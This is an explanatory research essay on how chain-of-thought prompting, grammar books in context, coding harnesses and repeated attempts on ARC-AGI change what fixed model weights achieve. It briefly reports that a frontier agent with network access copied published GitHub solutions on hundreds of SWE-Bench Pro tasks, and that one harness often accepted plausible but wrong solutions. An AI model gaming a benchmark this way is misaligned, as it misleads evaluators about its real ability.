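If chain of thought works mainly because it allows serial calculation, it should help most on problems that need a lot of calculation. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) tested this in two ways in *To CoT or not to CoT?*. They first searched 4,642 papers from three conferences and found 110 that compared chain of thought with direct answers, in 1,218 experiments. The average improvement was 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as sorting words or following a coin through a series of flips), 12.3 on maths and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, the average score was 56.8% with chain of thought and 56.1% without.

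They then ran 14 models on 20 datasets and saw the same pattern. Gains reached 66.9 points on GSM8K, but there was little or no difference on questions about common sense and reading comprehension. On MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, as much as 95% of the improvement came from items where the question or the model's output contained an equals sign.

Sprague and colleagues also tested planning and execution separately. They had models turn each maths problem into a short Python program, then either state the result immediately, work through the program in writing, or pass it to a Python interpreter. On many datasets, the program alone accounted for little of the gain. Working through it in writing helped much more, and using the interpreter usually worked best. For this kind of problem, chain of thought therefore partly makes up for the lack of a tool, and a harness that can run code would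 get better results from the same weights.

Their experiments mostly left out long-range planning and didn't give the direct answers an equal amount of computation. *Inference Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025) addresses some of these gaps. It tested nine models on calendar planning, navigation and spatial reasoning as well as maths and science, and found that step-by-step work can help on all of these tasks. Such work probably helps with questions that need many dependent steps rather than those that mostly need a fact or a judgement, and plenty of useful tasks outside maths need many dependent steps.

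### From a prompt to a trained habit

By 2024, few models needed to be asked to reason step by step. Sprague and colleagues note that ChatGPT and Llama 3.1 wrote out steps by default when given reasoning problems, because developers had included so much of this behavior in post-training. To measure the effect of chain of thought, researchers had to tell models to leave it out.

In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) measured how much chain-of-thought prompts still improve models' answers. They gave eight models the 198 hard science questions of GPQA Diamond, which Epoch AI's estimate also used, and ran each question 25 times per prompt. One prompt asked for an answer without explanation or thinking, and another said "Think step by step."

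For the five models without built-in reasoning, the chain-of-thought prompt generally raised the average score. The gain was 13.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 11.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 4.4% for GPT-4o-mini, which was not statistically significant. The prompt also made some models less consistent. The number of questions Gemini 1.5 Pro got right in all 25 runs fell by 17.2%. When the researchers didn't tell the models whether to reason or answer directly, many wrote out some steps anyway, so part of the measured gain came from removing the instruction to answer directly.

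The three reasoning models hardly benefited. Scores rose by 2.9% for o3-mini and 3.1% for o4-mini, and fell by 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, while answers took 20% to 80% longer. These models reason before their visible answer regardless of the prompt's instructions, so Meincke and colleagues had no condition without written reasoning. They tested the effect of adding slightly more, which doesn't show whether written reasoning still mattered.

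A better test is what newer models can do with no written steps. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures this by a model's time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Without written steps, the time horizon has been doubling about half as fast as in an earlier study by Kwa and colleagues, where agents could write out steps and it doubled every 182 days. Over two years, that means growing about 4-fold instead of about 16-fold. The two studies used different kinds of tasks, so the comparison is loose. But the trends diverge after GPT-4, and Redwood Research concludes that most of the improvement since then has come from reasoning in writing.

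So written steps became more useful, even though asking for them now adds almost no benefit. The behavior moved from the harness, H, to the model, M, where it works better than the prompt did because training also improved the steps. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, chain of thought has begun to work in smaller models as developers fine-tune for it, and they can transfer the behavior from a large model to one with orders of magnitude fewer parameters.

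Estimates of what a harness adds today should therefore leave out the survey's factor of 9 when the base model already reasons, because including it would count the same gain twice. Part of the gain still happens with frozen weights, since a user can let a reasoning model write for longer, as with the extended thinking in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A rule that counts only changes to weights would also have missed the prompt in 2022 and counted only the later training that built in the same behavior. Yet the prompt came first, cost almost nothing, and showed developers what was worth training for.

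## Translating a new language from a grammar book in the prompt

Chain of thought helps a model use what it learned in training, but a prompt can also supply information that training left out. Researchers have tested this with Kalamang, a language spoken by fewer than 200 people in the Indonesian part of New Guinea. Models learn almost no Kalamang in training, but they can translate simple sentences into it when the prompt includes a grammar book, a word list and some translated sentences.

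Translating a new language from a grammar book is an example of in-context learning, which Pichai and Hassabis describe in *Our next-generation model* as learning a new skill from information in the prompt without more fine-tuning. Few-shot prompting is a smaller example.

### The Kalamang test

Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues introduced the test in 2023, in *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book*. According to the newsletter *True Zero-shot MT*, the language Kalamang suited the test because it hardly appears in training data and has no close relative with many speakers, so a model can't get far by guessing from a similar language. The main material is a grammar by the linguist Eline Visser, which is 573 pages long according to Computer Weekly. The material also includes a word list and 375 Kalamang sentences with English translations, according to *Cartridges*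 (2025), a paper that uses the same test.

The usual score, chrF, measures how many short sequences of characters a translation shares with a reference translation, on a scale from 0 to 100. A word with the wrong ending still gets partial credit, and even a bad translation scores above zero because some letters match by chance.

For a human comparison, Tanzer learned Kalamang from the same materials. He read the grammar for more than ten hours, then translated the test sentences over several weeks, looking things up as he went. *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (Shaw, Mee and colleagues, 2025) lists the scores for translating into Kalamang. Tanzer scored 57.0. The best model of 2023 scored 45.8 with only part of the book, because the whole book didn't fit in its context window. In 2024 Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could read a million tokens at once, scored 59.1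 with the whole book. Shaw and colleagues also tested a newer model, GPT-4.1, without any materials, and it scored 17.4.

Google announced that Gemini had learned to translate into Kalamang about as well as a person learning from the same content. That comparison is less reliable than the scores suggest. For translations into English, Computer Weekly gives human ratings of 4.36 out of 6 for Gemini and 5.52 for the human learner. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) point out in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* that the learner, who wasn't fluent, rated both Gemini's translations and his own. They add that the test had only 50 sentences in each direction, all short and easy, and that the learner could have picked up Kalamang from the test itself.

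### Examples or explanations

Aycock and colleagues also questioned whether the model had learned from the grammatical explanations at all, since a grammar book also contains hundreds of translated examples. One Kalamang sentence in the book begins *bal se sor=at na*, "the dog ate the fish". *Bal* is dog, *sor* is fish, *=at* marks the object and *na* is the verb, so this example alone shows what three words mean, how to mark an object and that the verb comes after it.

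They split the book into its examples and its explanations and gave each part to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a cheaper version of Google's model. They scored the translations with chrF++, which also takes word order into account, so their numbers aren't comparable with those above.

| Text in the prompt | Tokens | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
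| Examples only | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Word list only | 9,000 | 29.1 | 27.9 |

Translations into English scored slightly higher when the prompt contained the book's examples without its explanations. For translation into Kalamang, the explanations seem to add 3.6 points, but the gap shrank to 0.7 when Aycock and colleagues formatted the examples more cleanly, with a label under each word. The explanations helped when they were the only text in the prompt, but less than a word list a ninth as long. Across all the prompts, scores rose with the share of the test's vocabulary that appeared in the prompt, and after accounting for this, the explanations had no significant effect. This is a correlation over a small number of prompts, so it doesn't rule out a small benefit from the explanations.

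Aycock and colleagues also tried changing the weights. They fine-tuned a translation model with 1.3 billion parameters on the book's sentence pairs, which took about an hour on one graphics processor. The model scored 34.2 translating into Kalamang, almost the same as Gemini with the whole book in its prompt, and 28.6 translating into English, clearly worse than Gemini. When they fine-tuned Gemini on the pairs, it scored 6 to 12 points lower than it did with the same pairs in its prompt.

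The compute-equivalent gain would be enormous here, as it was for Minerva on MATH, because more training on data with almost no Kalamang may never match the effect of the book. Yet an hour of training on the right sentences has about the same effect in one translation direction. The model lacked information, which a developer can supply with little compute through either the prompt or the weights.

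### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Newer models show the same pattern on Kalamang. GPT-4.1 scored 56.7 with the sentence pairs and 58.2 with the grammar added, a difference well within the margin of error. On Meta's *Llama 4* page, the larger of two models scored 54.0 translating into Kalamang with half the book and 50.8 with all of it.

Shaw and colleagues then tried Kanuri, a language of about 9.7 million speakers in and around Nigeria, with much harder sentences, such as one about a vendor whose competitive prices make the difference between a sale and a lost customer. GPT-4.1 scored 13.6 on general sentences without any materials, 17.7 with a dictionary and a 373-page grammar, and 19.2 with the dictionary and only the example sentences. A human linguist with all the books scored 19.3. The model again did about as well as a person with the same materials, but native speakers usually preferred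 a native translation to either. Easy test sentences explain much of the high Kalamang scores.

Two studies from 2026 report more favourable results for grammar. In *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction*, Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026) invented pairs of languages with made-up words, so no model could have seen them in training. The prompt contained a list of formal rules and no example translations. A rule might state that the verb comes before the object in one language and after it in the other, and the vocabulary was also written as rules. GPT-5 translated almost perfectly with the smallest grammars and shortest sentences, but its accuracy fell sharply as the grammars grew towards the several thousand rules that a human language needs. It had little trouble reordering words, and its most common mistakes included choosing the wrong word from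 the list and leaving words out.

*Reasoning over Grammar* (Pei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of prompt for two real languages, Xibe and Chintang. One listed dictionary entries and the grammar rules relevant to the sentence. The other arranged the same rules into a step-by-step analysis of that sentence, with blanks where the model had to fill in meanings. For Chintang, the analysis raised one model's chrF score by 11.9 points. But a program had built the analysis from grammatical annotations, which a new text wouldn't have. Models trained to write such analyses themselves learned the format but made many errors, and the gains were smaller.

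The evidence still supports the basic claim that a frozen model can gain a real ability from text it has never seen. There is less support for the suggestion that it learns from a grammar manual the way a student does, since most of the benefit on Kalamang came from words and example sentences. The 2026 studies show that models can apply grammar rules if the rules are few and explicit, or if someone has already matched them to the sentence. GPT-5 is more than a year old, so newer models may handle larger grammars.

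### Searching a larger store of text

The Kalamang grammar fits into a modern context window, but a company's records or a large library don't. For collections that large, a retrieval program searches the documents for passages that match the question and copies only the best matches into the prompt before calling the model. Changing a document in the collection changes what the model can answer, without any training.

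The search can look for shared words or characters. It can also compare embeddings, lists of numbers that a separate model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

Retrieving relevant examples can work better than using a long prompt, even when all the material fits in the context window. For each word in a test sentence, Aycock and colleagues looked up five example sentences containing similar strings of letters. With the resulting prompts, which averaged 800 tokens, the model scored 38.9 when translating into Kalamang, compared with 34.4 when given the whole book at 99,600 tokens. When translating into English, it scored 33.4, one point lower than with the book. The model probably finds useful examples more easily without 80,000 tokens of explanation around them.

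Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, built a fuller version, a program that retrieves two dictionary entries for each word, a few translated sentences and two passages from the grammar. With its weights frozen, a small model with 4 billion parameters scored 14.7 when translating into Kalamang without these texts and 25.6 with them. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train the model on other languages with the same kind of prompt, and its Kalamang score rose to 34.6. The training contained no Kalamang, so the extra 9 points came from using the prompt better.

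They also trained versions without one part of the prompt. The score was 26.3 without the dictionary, 27.3 without the sentences and 33.2 without the grammar passages, so grammar again mattered least. Fine-tuning the model to copy correct translations improved its results on the languages in the training set, but on four of five unfamiliar languages the model did worse than before training, even with the retrieved texts in the prompt.

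### Context as a temporary change of weights

A prompt and a fine-tuning run can have similar effects, and Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) proved in *Learning without training* that the two are, in one sense, mathematically related. In each layer, or block, of a transformer, attention produces a list of numbers for the current token. A small network then processes that list, first multiplying it by a weight matrix W.

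Let a be the list that attention produces for some token without the added context, and a′ the list with it. The network then computes Wa′ instead of Wa. Dherin and colleagues showed that the block would give exactly the same output without the context if W changed by

ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

where aᵀ is a written as a row and ‖a‖² is the sum of its squared entries. The proof takes one line. Since aᵀa = ‖a‖², multiplying ΔW by a gives W(a′ − a), so (W + ΔW)a = Wa + W(a′ − a) = Wa′. The change has rank one, which means that every row of ΔW is a multiple of the same row, aᵀ. Of all the changes that match Wa′ in this way, it is the smallest, measured by the sum of its squared entries.

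For a two-by-two example, let W have rows (1, 2) and (2, 1), and suppose the context changes a = (1, 1) into a′ = (3, 1).

1. The difference a′ − a is (2, 0), and W turns it into (2, 4).
2. ‖a‖² is 1 + 1 = 2, so ΔW has rows (1, 1) and (2, 2).
3. The new matrix W + ΔW has rows (2, 3) and (4, 3), and multiplying it by a gives (5, 7).
4. The original W multiplied by a′ also gives (5, 7).

The new matrix is only right for this token. Suppose another token has the list (1, −1) without the context and (1, 0) with it. The original W turns (1, 0) into (1, 2), so the new matrix should turn (1, −1) into (1, 2) as well. Instead it gives (−1, 1), the same output W gives without the context. Each token therefore needs its own ΔW, and Dherin and colleagues note that in general no single fixed change reproduces the effect of a context exactly.

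Real blocks also have a shortcut that carries a token's values past the attention layer, which adds a second correction to the formula. Dherin and colleagues checked the full version on a ten-layer transformer they had trained on simple line-fitting problems, and the two calculations agreed to about one part in a million. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends the result to every position in the text and to later blocks with more realistic components, and also tests it on simple line-fitting.

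The result doesn't mean that a prompt trains the model. The computer doesn't calculate ΔW when it runs a prompt, and the stored weights don't change, regardless of how a legal definition of training might treat the equivalence. Unlike fine-tuning, which lasts, the grammar book stops having an effect once it leaves the context window. The harness has to supply the text again next time, from the book or from notes the agent saved.

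Dherin and colleagues tried to make the effect last. They fitted a single fixed weight change to as many as 100 inputs, and with enough inputs, that change came close to reproducing the context's effect on new inputs too. Storing it would actually edit the weights. But they used a one-layer model on line-fitting problems, which is much simpler than compressing a grammar book into the weights of a large model.

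The formula is also little help in predicting how much a prompt can achieve. It holds for any text and any weights, including random ones, so a page of nonsense produces a rank-one change just as a grammar book does. How useful the change is depends on what the model has already learned in training. Aycock and colleagues gave the book's examples to both Gemini and Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion parameters. Llama's score for translating into Kalamang rose from 2.7 to 9.7, while Gemini's rose from 11.0 to 30.8.

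## The same model in different coding harnesses

Unlike a grammar book, which only gives a frozen model more to read, a coding harness also lets the model run commands and see the results. The reported effect of switching harnesses ranges from nothing to more than 50 percentage points. The studies with the largest gains mostly start from a harness that can't do the job properly. Studies that compare several working harnesses tend to find similar scores but quite different costs.

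### Designing the loop

Nearly all coding agents run the loop from the earlier date bug example. The model reads the record so far, requests a tool, reads the result and revises its work. It repeats these steps until it submits the work or reaches a limit on time, money or turns.

The harness's builder has to design three parts of this loop. The interface is the set of commands the model can use and the format of their results. The context policy determines how much of the record the model reads at each step. A long job can produce more output than fits in the context window, and old output can mislead the model once the code has changed. The stopping rule determines when the run ends and what happens to unfinished work. A stricter rule wastes less compute on runs that are making no progress, but it also cuts off more fixes that were nearly done.

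### SWE-agent in 2024

*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) tested these choices on SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 tasks from 12 popular Python projects. Each task starts from a real problem report, and the agent has to change the code so that hidden tests pass.

Under plain retrieval, a search program picked the files that best matched the report, and the model then wrote its changes in one go without running anything. GPT-4 Turbo solved 1.31% of the tasks this way and 12.47% in SWE-agent, with the same weights. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked tasks, leaderboard results in *UTBoost* (2025) show the same model scoring 2.8% with retrieval and 22.4% in SWE-agent. Agents have since improved, and the best now solve about 99% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2, a revised version of SWE-bench's successor.

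Yang and colleagues used 300 of the tasks to test which parts of the harness mattered. The model solved 2.7% of them with retrieval, 11.0% as an agent with only an ordinary Linux command line, and 18.0% with SWE-agent. Just over half of the gain therefore came from letting the model run commands, and the rest from better tools.

Those tools were simple. A file viewer showed 100 lines at a time, an edit command replaced a range of lines and displayed the result, and a search command listed up to 50 matches. A syntax checker rejected edits that would have broken the file. The harness kept the last five results in full and shortened older ones to a single line each. Yang and colleagues then changed one part at a time:

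| Change to SWE-agent | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 18.0% |
| No edit command | 10.3% |
| Edit command without the syntax checker | 15.0% |
| Viewer shows 30 lines | 14.3% |
| Viewer shows the whole file | 12.7% |
| No search commands | 15.7% |
| Search shows one match at a time | 12.0% |
| Full record of earlier results | 15.0% |
| No worked example in the prompt | 16.3% |

Three points is only nine tasks, so chance may explain some of the smaller drops. Editors made for people often step through search matches one at a time. Surprisingly, the model did worse with that kind of search than with no search command at all. It tended to go through every match, which could use up its budget or context window. The syntax checker probably helped because one mistake often led to another. An attempt to edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but that fell to 57.2% after one failed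 edit.

When a task reached its $4 budget, the harness stopped the model and submitted whatever changes it had made. This limit probably lowered the score only slightly, since the model submitted 93% of its successful solutions before reaching it.

### Large gaps since then

The most striking recent figure comes from Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-SWE-Bench*, who tested general-purpose agent programs on 350 coding tasks. One of these programs, OpenClaw, needs an adapter, a piece of code that passes it the task and collects its answer. With a bare adapter, a model called GLM 5.1 solved 19.3% of the tasks. With a full adapter it solved 71.2%. (An earlier version of the paper gave 19.1% and 73.4%.)

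Under the bare adapter, the model had to write its changes as a patch, a text format that lists old and new lines with their line numbers. One wrong number or missing line break can make a patch unusable, and the grading program couldn't apply 69.1% of the patches the model wrote. Under the full adapter, the model edited the files with tools, and the benchmark's software then produced the patch. Fewer than 1.5% of these patches failed to apply.

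With the bare adapter, 30.9% of the patches applied and 19.3% solved the task, so about 62% of the usable patches succeeded. With the full adapter, about 72% did. If all of the bare adapter's patches had applied and 62% had still succeeded, it would have scored a little over 60%. By this rough estimate, about four-fifths of the 52-point gain came from fixing the output format rather than from better coding. The true share may be smaller, because the patches that applied were probably shorter and for easier tasks.

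*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2025) reports gaps nearly as large on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's o3 solved 46% of them in SWE-agent but none in a generalist harness that the researchers had built for many kinds of tasks, although the failed run cost $586. GPT-4.1 dropped from 44% to 2%, while Claude Opus 4.1 with high reasoning effort dropped only from 54% to 46%. On a benchmark about reproducing scientific papers, o3 scored 22% in the same generalist harness, close to the 24% in a specialised one. Its zero on the SWE-bench tasks therefore probably reflects a bad fit between that model, that harness and bug-fixing tasks, and is weak evidence of how much a good harness can add.

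Some large gaps appear even when the baseline isn't obviously broken. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that the harness often matters more than the model on long tasks when the models are about equally capable. In one of their examples, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on the original SWE-Bench Pro in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. That 9.5-point gain is larger than the 4.9-point spread among six leading models in the standard harness.

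This shows that a harness can change a ranking, but it's weak support for the broader claim. The six models score within 5 points of each other, so almost any other difference looks large by comparison, and adding an older model would reverse the result. Agents could also find solutions to the original benchmark's tasks online. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* reports that one frontier model with network access copied published solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. After GitHub was blocked, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. A harness with better web access could therefore have raised scores without making the model better at programming.

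Zheng and colleagues found a similar leak in their own tasks, where the project's stored history still contained the later fix. After they removed it, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 8 points lower in the same harness.

### Comparing harnesses that work

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two models in three open-source harnesses, Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK. The test used 50 command-line tasks and limited each run to 15 minutes. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 48% of the tasks in Goose and 50% in each of the others, while MiniMax M2.5 solved 38% in Goose and 46% in each of the others. Even the 8-point gap is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 0 to 18 points.

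Harnesses with similar average scores can still differ on particular kinds of work. On eight tasks that involved writing a program from scratch, OpenHands-SDK succeeded in 11 of 16 runs (69%), compared with 6 (38%) for each of the other two, though the difference could be luck. The harnesses also failed in different ways. By Vats and Golev's classification, OpenHands-SDK accepted a plausible but wrong solution 14 times and the other two never did, so its users would have to check its work more carefully.

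The headline result is that OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. This ratio is probably too high, although Vats and Golev consider it robust. Goose's reported totals come to about 14,000 tokens per task over 18 to 25 turns, or 550 to 750 tokens per turn. A harness normally resends the whole conversation every turn, and the instructions alone could take up that many tokens. Goose's counter may therefore leave out most of the repeated text, while the counts for OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK include it. Those two differ by a factor of only 1.4 with Qwen and 1.8 with MiniMax.

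Zheng and colleagues' main experiment covers more harnesses and has better cost data. They ran three models in seven harnesses, all with the full adapter, and repeated every combination three times. The gap between the best and worst harness was 10 points for GLM 5.1, 10 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and 24 for Qwen 3.6-flash. GenericAgent, a harness built to save tokens, scored lowest with all three models. The gaps shrink to 4, 6 and 10 points without GenericAgent and a variant that another program had evolved from it on the test tasks themselves. Spending more didn't reliably improve results. With the DeepSeek model, the cost of all 350 tasks ranged from $12 in GenericAgent, which solved 71.5%, to $99 in a harness that solved 76.1%, while the best harness solved 81.7% for $36.

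A harder test for the value of harness engineering is whether a polished product beats the simplest loop that works. Several studies use mini-SWE-agent for this, a small harness from the developers of SWE-agent in which the model's only tool is the command line. Williams, Farris and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Serve*, tested it on 53 difficult changes to a program that runs language models for many users at once. SWE-Bench Pro V2 compares it with two harnesses that have separate tools for reading, searching and editing:

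| Study | Model | mini-SWE-agent | Other harnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.5% | 73.6% (Codex) |
| Williams and colleagues | Claude Opus 5 | 75.5% | 69.8% (Claude Code) |
| *SWE-Bench Pro V2* | GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% (Pi), 96.4% (OpenCode) |
| *SWE-Bench Pro V2* | Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% (Pi), 97.7% (OpenCode) |
| *SWE-Bench Pro V2* | Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% (Pi), 91.6% (OpenCode) |

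The scores above 95% leave a better harness little room to show an advantage, but that can't explain the results of Williams and colleagues. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) compares mini-SWE-agent with three other harnesses, Codex, OpenHands-SDK and Pi, using four models. None of the twelve combinations of these other harnesses and models did better than mini-SWE-agent, and five did worse by more than chance would explain. A better harness had room to show an advantage here too, since Claude Opus 5.5 in mini-SWE-agent completed only 39 of the 58 chains of coding requests.

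METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, found much the same with older models. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares models' time horizons in these two products and in METR's own general harnesses. METR used ReAct, a simple loop of reasoning and acting, for Claude Opus 4.5 and Triframe for GPT-5. In Triframe, one call to the model produces advice, several others propose actions, and several more rate them. The harness then carries out the highest-rated action.

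METR then resampled the results many times to see how often each product came out ahead. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference is statistically significant. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result.

These tests may underestimate the commercial products, which their developers designed for programmers who check in and reply. METR's tasks have no user, yet GPT-5 in Codex often ended by reporting on its work and offering to do more if the user wanted. METR also thought small changes to the products, such as prompting the agent not to give up early, might help moderately.

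Elaborate harnesses did better in older comparisons. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 52.8% on SWE-bench Verified in mini-SWE-agent and 63.7% in its developer's harness. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 64.9% and 72.7%, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 74.2% and 76.2%. The gap may have shrunk because stronger models need less help, but the developers' settings, such as the number of retries, may also have differed.

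### How the baseline changes the gain

A harness gain is the difference between two scores, so it depends on the starting harness as much as on the new one. In the table below, each group of three rows has the same final score but different starting harnesses. The figures come from Yang et al. and Zheng et al.

| Final score | Compared with | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo in SWE-agent, 18.0% | plain retrieval | 15.3 |
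| GPT-4 Turbo in SWE-agent, 18.0% | command line, no worked example | 10.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo in SWE-agent, 18.0% | command line, with a worked example | 7.0 |
| GLM 5.1 in OpenClaw, 71.2% | OpenClaw with the bare adapter | 51.9 |
| GLM 5.1 in OpenClaw, 71.2% | GenericAgent | 8.3 |
| GLM 5.1 in OpenClaw, 71.2% | Hermes Agent, the best of the seven | −1.9 |

All six numbers are correct, but they measure different things. Most of the 51.9 is performance lost to a broken output format. The 15.3 includes the benefit of being able to run code at all. The other four measure how much one working harness improves on another, which is what a developer choosing between products wants to know.

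The choice of baseline can affect the reported gain even in a careful paper. Yang and colleagues report in their introduction that SWE-agent gains 10.7 points over a plain command line, but SWE-agent's prompt included a worked example and the baseline's didn't. The gain is 9 points when neither prompt has an example and 7 when both do.

Sorting the baselines this way removes most of the disagreement between the recent studies. Gaps of 40 points or more come from harnesses that lost the model's work or didn't suit the task. Working harnesses usually score within about 10 points of each other, and often closer. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, offers the untested intuition that success rises with a harness's complexity, but with diminishing returns. The results for mini-SWE-agent are consistent with this.

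There are exceptions. *Position* (2026), a paper on the problems of coding benchmarks, reports that Claude Opus 4.6's scores vary by 20 points or more across harnesses on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Those scores are leaderboard entries from different organisations, which may have adjusted their harnesses to the benchmark by hand or with automated methods. Gains from adjusting a harness to known tasks may not carry over to new ones. Scores also vary with computing resources and chance, even when the model and harness stay the same.

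### Why these gains have no compute-equivalent figure

The gain from SWE-agent has the same problem as the date bug. Without a harness, GPT-4 Turbo can't change a file, so no amount of extra training would bring it to 12.47%.

Plain retrieval gives a score above zero, but it may not solve this problem, because it is itself a simple harness that limits what any model can achieve. Some fixes depend on a file that the search missed, or on an error that appears only when the code runs. If those tasks keep the best possible retrieval score below the target score, no amount of training can close the gap.

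Drawing a straight line through the scores anyway gives an implausibly large value, as it did for Minerva. Claude 3 Opus scored 3.79% with retrieval, 2.48 points more than GPT-4 Turbo. Suppose, purely for illustration, that it had taken ten times the training compute. SWE-agent added 11.16 points, so its gain would be

10^(11.16/2.48) ≈ 32,000

and a small change in either retrieval score would change the answer several-fold.

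The measure does make sense for comparing two working harnesses, which is the comparison Davidson and colleagues suggested. If a richer harness scores no higher than the simple loop, its compute-equivalent gain over that loop is at most 1. Richer harnesses scored no higher with the strongest models that Williams and colleagues tested, or with any of the four models in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*. These results apply to coding tasks that last minutes to hours, and longer projects may depend more on how a harness handles its record.

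Going from no loop to a working loop is therefore the large step, and nobody can express its size in FLOP. The developers of mini-SWE-agent advertise it as an agent in 100 lines of code, so anyone who has a model's weights can easily add a loop. A safety test without the loop would badly underestimate what those weights can do.

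## Repeated attempts and refinement on the ARC-AGI puzzles

A harness that can run code can also make many attempts at one task, or send a failed attempt back to the model for repair. ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles, is useful for comparing the gains from these methods with their cost, because the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, publishes the cost per puzzle next to each score. On the second version of the benchmark, two leading harnesses scored at least 20 points above their main model alone, at 20 to 40 times the cost. Gains like these require some way to recognise a right answer.

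### Puzzles that come with their own tests

Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, typically three, with every cell in one of ten colours. The same hidden rule turns the input grid into the output grid in every pair, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new input. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) explain that every puzzle follows a different rule, so nobody can prepare for a particular one. The solver gets two attempts at each new grid.

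The examples don't always determine the rule. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a puzzle where something flows downward like water in all the examples, but one of the new grids also has walls that block the flow.

A model can write out the answer grid directly, or it can write a short program that carries out the rule. A program can be tested, because the harness can run it on the example inputs and compare the results with the known outputs. This allows two ways of using test-time compute. In sampling, the harness prompts the model for a large number of independent programs, discards those that fail an example, and runs the rest on the new input. In revision, it selects a promising program and prompts the model to correct it, given the errors in its output. Revision makes use of earlier errors but can keep reworking a bad idea, while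 sampling covers more ideas.

Both leave the weights frozen, unlike the winning system in the Foundation's 2025 contest, which fine-tuned a model on each puzzle's examples before answering.

### Eight thousand programs per puzzle

*Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (Greenblatt, 2024) reported the best-known early result. For each puzzle, GPT-4o wrote about 5,000 Python programs, then about 3,000 revisions of the 12 that came closest to fitting the examples. The harness submitted the three most common answers among the programs that fitted every example. This solved 50% of 100 public puzzles from the first version of ARC-AGI, with a standard error of 5 points. The rules have since changed to allow only two answers per puzzle, which would have lowered the score by 2 points.

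With sampling alone, each doubling of the number of programs added about 3 points. The best prompt reached 34% with 2,048 programs, and the same trend implies about 10% with 8 programs. All the prompts together reached 37%, and revision added another 13 points. At 3 points per doubling, gaining those 13 points through sampling would take more than four doublings, and Greenblatt estimated that it would have required 100,000 programs. By that estimate, 3,000 revisions raised the score as much as about 95,000 new programs would have.

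The result also depended on human effort. Greenblatt spent six days on the method, much of that time on writing prompts and text descriptions of the grids. The descriptions were needed because GPT-4o couldn't reliably read colours from images larger than 12 by 12 cells. With the first prompt, Greenblatt would have had to sample about 43,000 programs to reach 37%.

The result was less of a record than the title suggests. Commenters pointed out that an earlier system had scored 52% on the public puzzles but only 34% on a private set. ARC Prize later credited Greenblatt's method with 43%, using 2,048 programs per puzzle. Drops like this are common. According to the survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), eight systems scored 5 to 38 points lower on the Foundation's semi-private puzzles than on the public ones.

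### Verified scores on ARC-AGI-2

The Foundation released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in 2025. Later that year it gave harnesses built on commercial models their own leaderboard category. The scores below are for the semi-private puzzles, on which the Foundation runs the tests itself.

| System | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro alone | 31% | $0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Pro in Poetiq's harness | 54% | $30.57 |
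| GPT-5.2 alone, highest reasoning setting | 52.9% | $1.90 |
| Land's harness, mostly GPT-5.2 | 72.9% | $38.99 |

Tom's Guide's *This tiny AI startup just crushed Google’s Gemini 3* describes a harness from the startup Poetiq that has an off-the-shelf model generate, criticise, refine and verify an answer, without any fine-tuning. On 120 puzzles, Gemini 3 Pro would solve about 37 for $97 alone and about 65 for $3,668 in the harness. The 28 extra puzzles would therefore cost nearly $130 each, compared with $2.60 for each puzzle the model solves alone. A human panel solved all the puzzles for $17 each.

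Poetiq also reported similar gains with Claude Opus 4.5, at about $60 per puzzle, so the harness wasn't tied to one model. But ARC Prize (2025) describes the refinement harnesses it had seen as domain-specific.

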